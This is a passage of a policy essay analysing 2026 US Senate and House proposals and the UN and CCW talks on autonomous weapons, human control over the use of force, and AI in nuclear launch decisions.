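The loitering munition discussed earlier can find its own targets but is approved to attack only those an operator selects. If a statute required the senior review, the Pentagon could not abolish the review by reissuing the directive, so commanders could not switch the munition to autonomous attacks on their own authority. Senior officials could still approve the switch, and if Congress copied the review exactly as it stands, the deputy secretary could still waive the review.

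### Senator Kelly's amendment

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, tried to define human involvement. His amendment, which the committee adopted, requires "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which he had introduced on 4 June, defines this as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the situation in which the weapon operates, supervise the weapon, intervene or stop it, and ensure that it complies with the law.

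Unlike the directive, Kelly's bill covers any AI capability the Pentagon operates, as well as autonomous weapons, so it seems to include software that ranks targets for a person to approve. It would also require systems to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, such records could show whether a model's ranking had discouraged anyone from checking the target.

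The bill has no waiver clause, but two qualifiers could serve the same purpose. The design requirements apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duties to let people supervise a weapon and stop it apply only "when appropriate given system design". People cannot supervise or stop a drone that attacks after losing its radio link, so its design would arguably exempt it from those duties. That exemption would avoid the official's signature that a waiver needs and the notice to Congress that current law also requires.

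Kelly's bill adds a new reviewer. Before the Pentagon could field a weapon capable of selecting and engaging targets without human supervision, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify that the weapon allows for ultimate human responsibility. The director is independent of the offices that develop weapons, so this check is better than one run by the weapon's sponsors. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds.

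O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, overstate the amendment's effect when they write that it would effectively override Trump's revision of the directive by keeping people in the "kill chain". The bill allows fully autonomous weapons after certification, and its qualifiers let the Pentagon decide how much intervention a given design permits. Kelly himself voted against the defense bill, citing its cost and Trump's defiance of Congress over the war with Iran.

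### Senator Schiff's bill

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the strictest of the proposals on 8 June. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and require that commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". Because the act uses the word "control", which the Pentagon has kept out of its policy, it would probably satisfy the condition in OpenAI's clause for every weapon it covers. The commander would not necessarily have to approve each attack, though, and may be far from the fighting, because the act designates the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon.

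Schiff's bill also avoids the problem of the missing date by tying weapons to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025". Because this reference is static, a later rewrite of the principles would not loosen the law. The Pentagon would also have to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect, whereas the public learned about the landmine memo only after it was in force.

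Two of the bill's prohibitions don't depend on anyone's judgment of what is appropriate. One would bar an armed drone that loses its communications from attacking targets an operator had not already selected. The other would bar using AI to remove a person from the chain of decisions critical to a president's choices, including those on nuclear weapons. This second prohibition would restore by statute roughly what Trump's June memorandum rescinded.

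The bill's exceptions and reporting rules leave ways around its requirements. It exempts mines, cyber tools and systems whose sole purpose is to identify targets. Another exemption covers defenses that must act too fast for a person to authorize each shot, provided that death or serious injury is not a foreseeable result. The second item in that exemption is "unmanned aircraft systems", which presumably was meant to cover defenses against drones but describes the drones themselves. The bill is also inconsistent about weapons that fail to comply. The defense secretary must "immediately cease all use" of any such weapon found in an initial review, yet the accompanying plan may include a national security justification for continuing to use it.

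| Proposal | What it fixes | Who could make exceptions | Who is told | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee text | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons; the existing senior review | Nobody on nuclear launch; the Pentagon decides what judgment is "appropriate" | Congress, about incidents and testing | Senior officials and the test director |
| Kelly's bill | People able to supervise and stop a weapon | No formal waiver; the Pentagon decides what is practicable | Defense committees, usually twice a year | Test director |
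| HALO Act | An accountable commander; AI principles as of January 2025 | No formal waiver; the secretary may offer a justification for a weapon that fails | Defense, intelligence and judiciary committees; the public, before the principles change | Three senior officials at each stage |

In all three proposals, the reviewers work for the Pentagon, and neither Kelly's bill nor Schiff's gives an outsider a right to sue. Derogation clauses worked best where a national court could rule against the government, which none of the three proposals provides for. Congress can also enforce limits through spending. It used its control of the budget to hold the Reagan administration to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, and a 2023 bill on nuclear launch would have barred the use of federal funds. A spending ban would be harder to ignore than a duty to "ensure" something, since officials who violate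 the ban also break a separate law.

### The House text and the bill in December

The House version prescribes much less. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* says it mandates updates to the policies on AI and autonomous weapons. Trump had already ordered an update. Because the House mandate doesn't prescribe what the update must contain, Congress could read the new policies, but the Pentagon would decide what they say.

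The committee's text stalled on 14 July, when the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its bill, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate still had only the committee's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The senators who wanted the AI rules therefore entered the final negotiations without the backing of a full Senate vote. That month the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

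Negotiators produced a compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. It still awaited a final vote, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Bombshell* (2026). Its titles on procurement and research cover autonomous defenses against small drones, the autonomy of unmanned ships and the security of data in AI systems, but none of their section headings mentions human judgment, nuclear launch or an incident repository. The Senate's rules on autonomous weapons could still be in a later title, as last year's requirement to report waivers was, but it is unconfirmed whether any of them survived.

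### The Geneva talks

A treaty could bind other armies as well as the American one. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with protocols on particular weapons, such as one that bans blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2023 a group of government experts has drafted elements of a possible instrument. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

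The group's recent drafts have two tiers. The first prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the law of war, such as those that cannot be aimed at a military target. The second regulates the rest by limiting their targets, duration and area of operation, and by requiring human judgment and control suited to the context.

The first tier has the same weakness as a pledge tied to current policy, because it forbids only what the law already forbids, as did an American-led proposal of 2023. The second tier would add a new requirement, but "suited to the context" leaves each army to decide how much control a situation needs. But the drafts do contain the word "control", and limits on time and area are easier to check than a standard of judgment.

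Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. A rule about what a weapon may attack leaves less to interpretation than a rule about how much judgment someone exercised. A ban on weapons designed to attack people also wouldn't affect missile defenses.

The review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 was supposed to decide what to do with the draft, which *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described as a possible basis for a future instrument. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be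 legally binding. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to the United States and Russia. Both have opposed a binding treaty for years, mostly arguing that existing law is enough. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban, but it defines the banned weapons by features such as being impossible to stop once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by banning it.

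Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favor halfway through the conference. Most of them do not build autonomous weapons.

### The General Assembly

States that want a treaty can go to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for consultations on autonomous weapons, with American support. A year later more than 150 states backed a follow-up resolution, but this time the United States and Russia voted against it. Neither resolution is binding. The UN secretary-general had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, and they will miss that date.

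A majority could negotiate a treaty through the Assembly without the major military powers, as it did in 2017, when 122 states adopted a ban on nuclear weapons that no nuclear-armed state has joined. A ban on autonomous weapons made this way might have excellent compliance for the reason Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave, which is that its members would have promised only what they meant to do anyway. It could still influence outsiders, though probably only weakly. For example, two presidents moved American landmine policy towards the Ottawa Convention, but another reversed the change both times.

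### Adversaries that accept no limit

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any American policy has to consider what adversaries are doing, "because we're going to have to be able to respond". The Geneva conference gives his worry some support, as do the countries on Russia's border that left the landmine treaty when they felt threatened.

The objection has less force against the proposals now before Congress, which allow autonomous weapons and mainly require reviews, records and a means of stopping them. American commanders have reasons to want those whatever Russia does, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target is ineffective against any adversary. It is also unclear what the United States would gain by letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons. The objection is much stronger against a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Governments could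 answer it with a clause like the one in the 1936 naval treaty, which released a party only after a rival had built a larger ship and the party had given notice. None of the American bills contains such a clause. Schiff and Kelly may have seen no need for one, since Congress can amend its own laws, but an exit defined in advance would give the Pentagon less reason to seek a vaguer one.

### Definitions that age

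Rounds also told NOTUS that innovation moves so fast that a new policy may be out of date within six months. Software that assigns targets to whole swarms already fits poorly into definitions written for single weapons. Paul Lushenko, another expert whom Small Wars Journal consulted, adds that designers can argue they have built the human checks into the weapon itself, which makes "human oversight" hard to define.

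The core definition of an autonomous weapon has barely changed since 2012, and both Senate bills reuse it, Schiff's with small additions. A rule about which decisions a person must make should also age more slowly than a rule about particular technology. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 directive, values its flexibility but told NOTUS that Congress could usefully enshrine "the centrality of the human in making the decision about the use of force". Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so it can correct an outdated definition within about twelve months. The risk of outdated definitions is therefore a reason to revise a statute regularly, but a fairly weak reason to leave the matter to the Pentagon. An expiry date, like the one on the Belmarsh detention power, would force the revision.

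### The need for speed

No person can approve each shot against a volley of incoming missiles, so Kelly's Senate bill protects interceptors that work under human supervision. Schiff's exempts defenses that have too little time for individual approval, except where people are likely to be hurt. Exempting a class of weapon in the text answers this objection to a fixed rule without loosening the standard for other weapons.

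The hard case is an attack drone under jamming. Schiff's rule on lost communications would let the drone finish an attack on a target that an operator had already chosen, but would stop it from choosing a new one. In a war like Ukraine's, where jamming is routine, an army could lose many of its drones when it needs them most. Kelly's bill calls for manual control under jamming "when appropriate given system design", which avoids those losses largely by giving up the rule. Congress has to choose between a firm limit on these drones and full use of them. If it wants an exception for jamming, it could at least specify the targets, such as armored vehicles away from towns, and require a named commander to authorize the area and time in advance.
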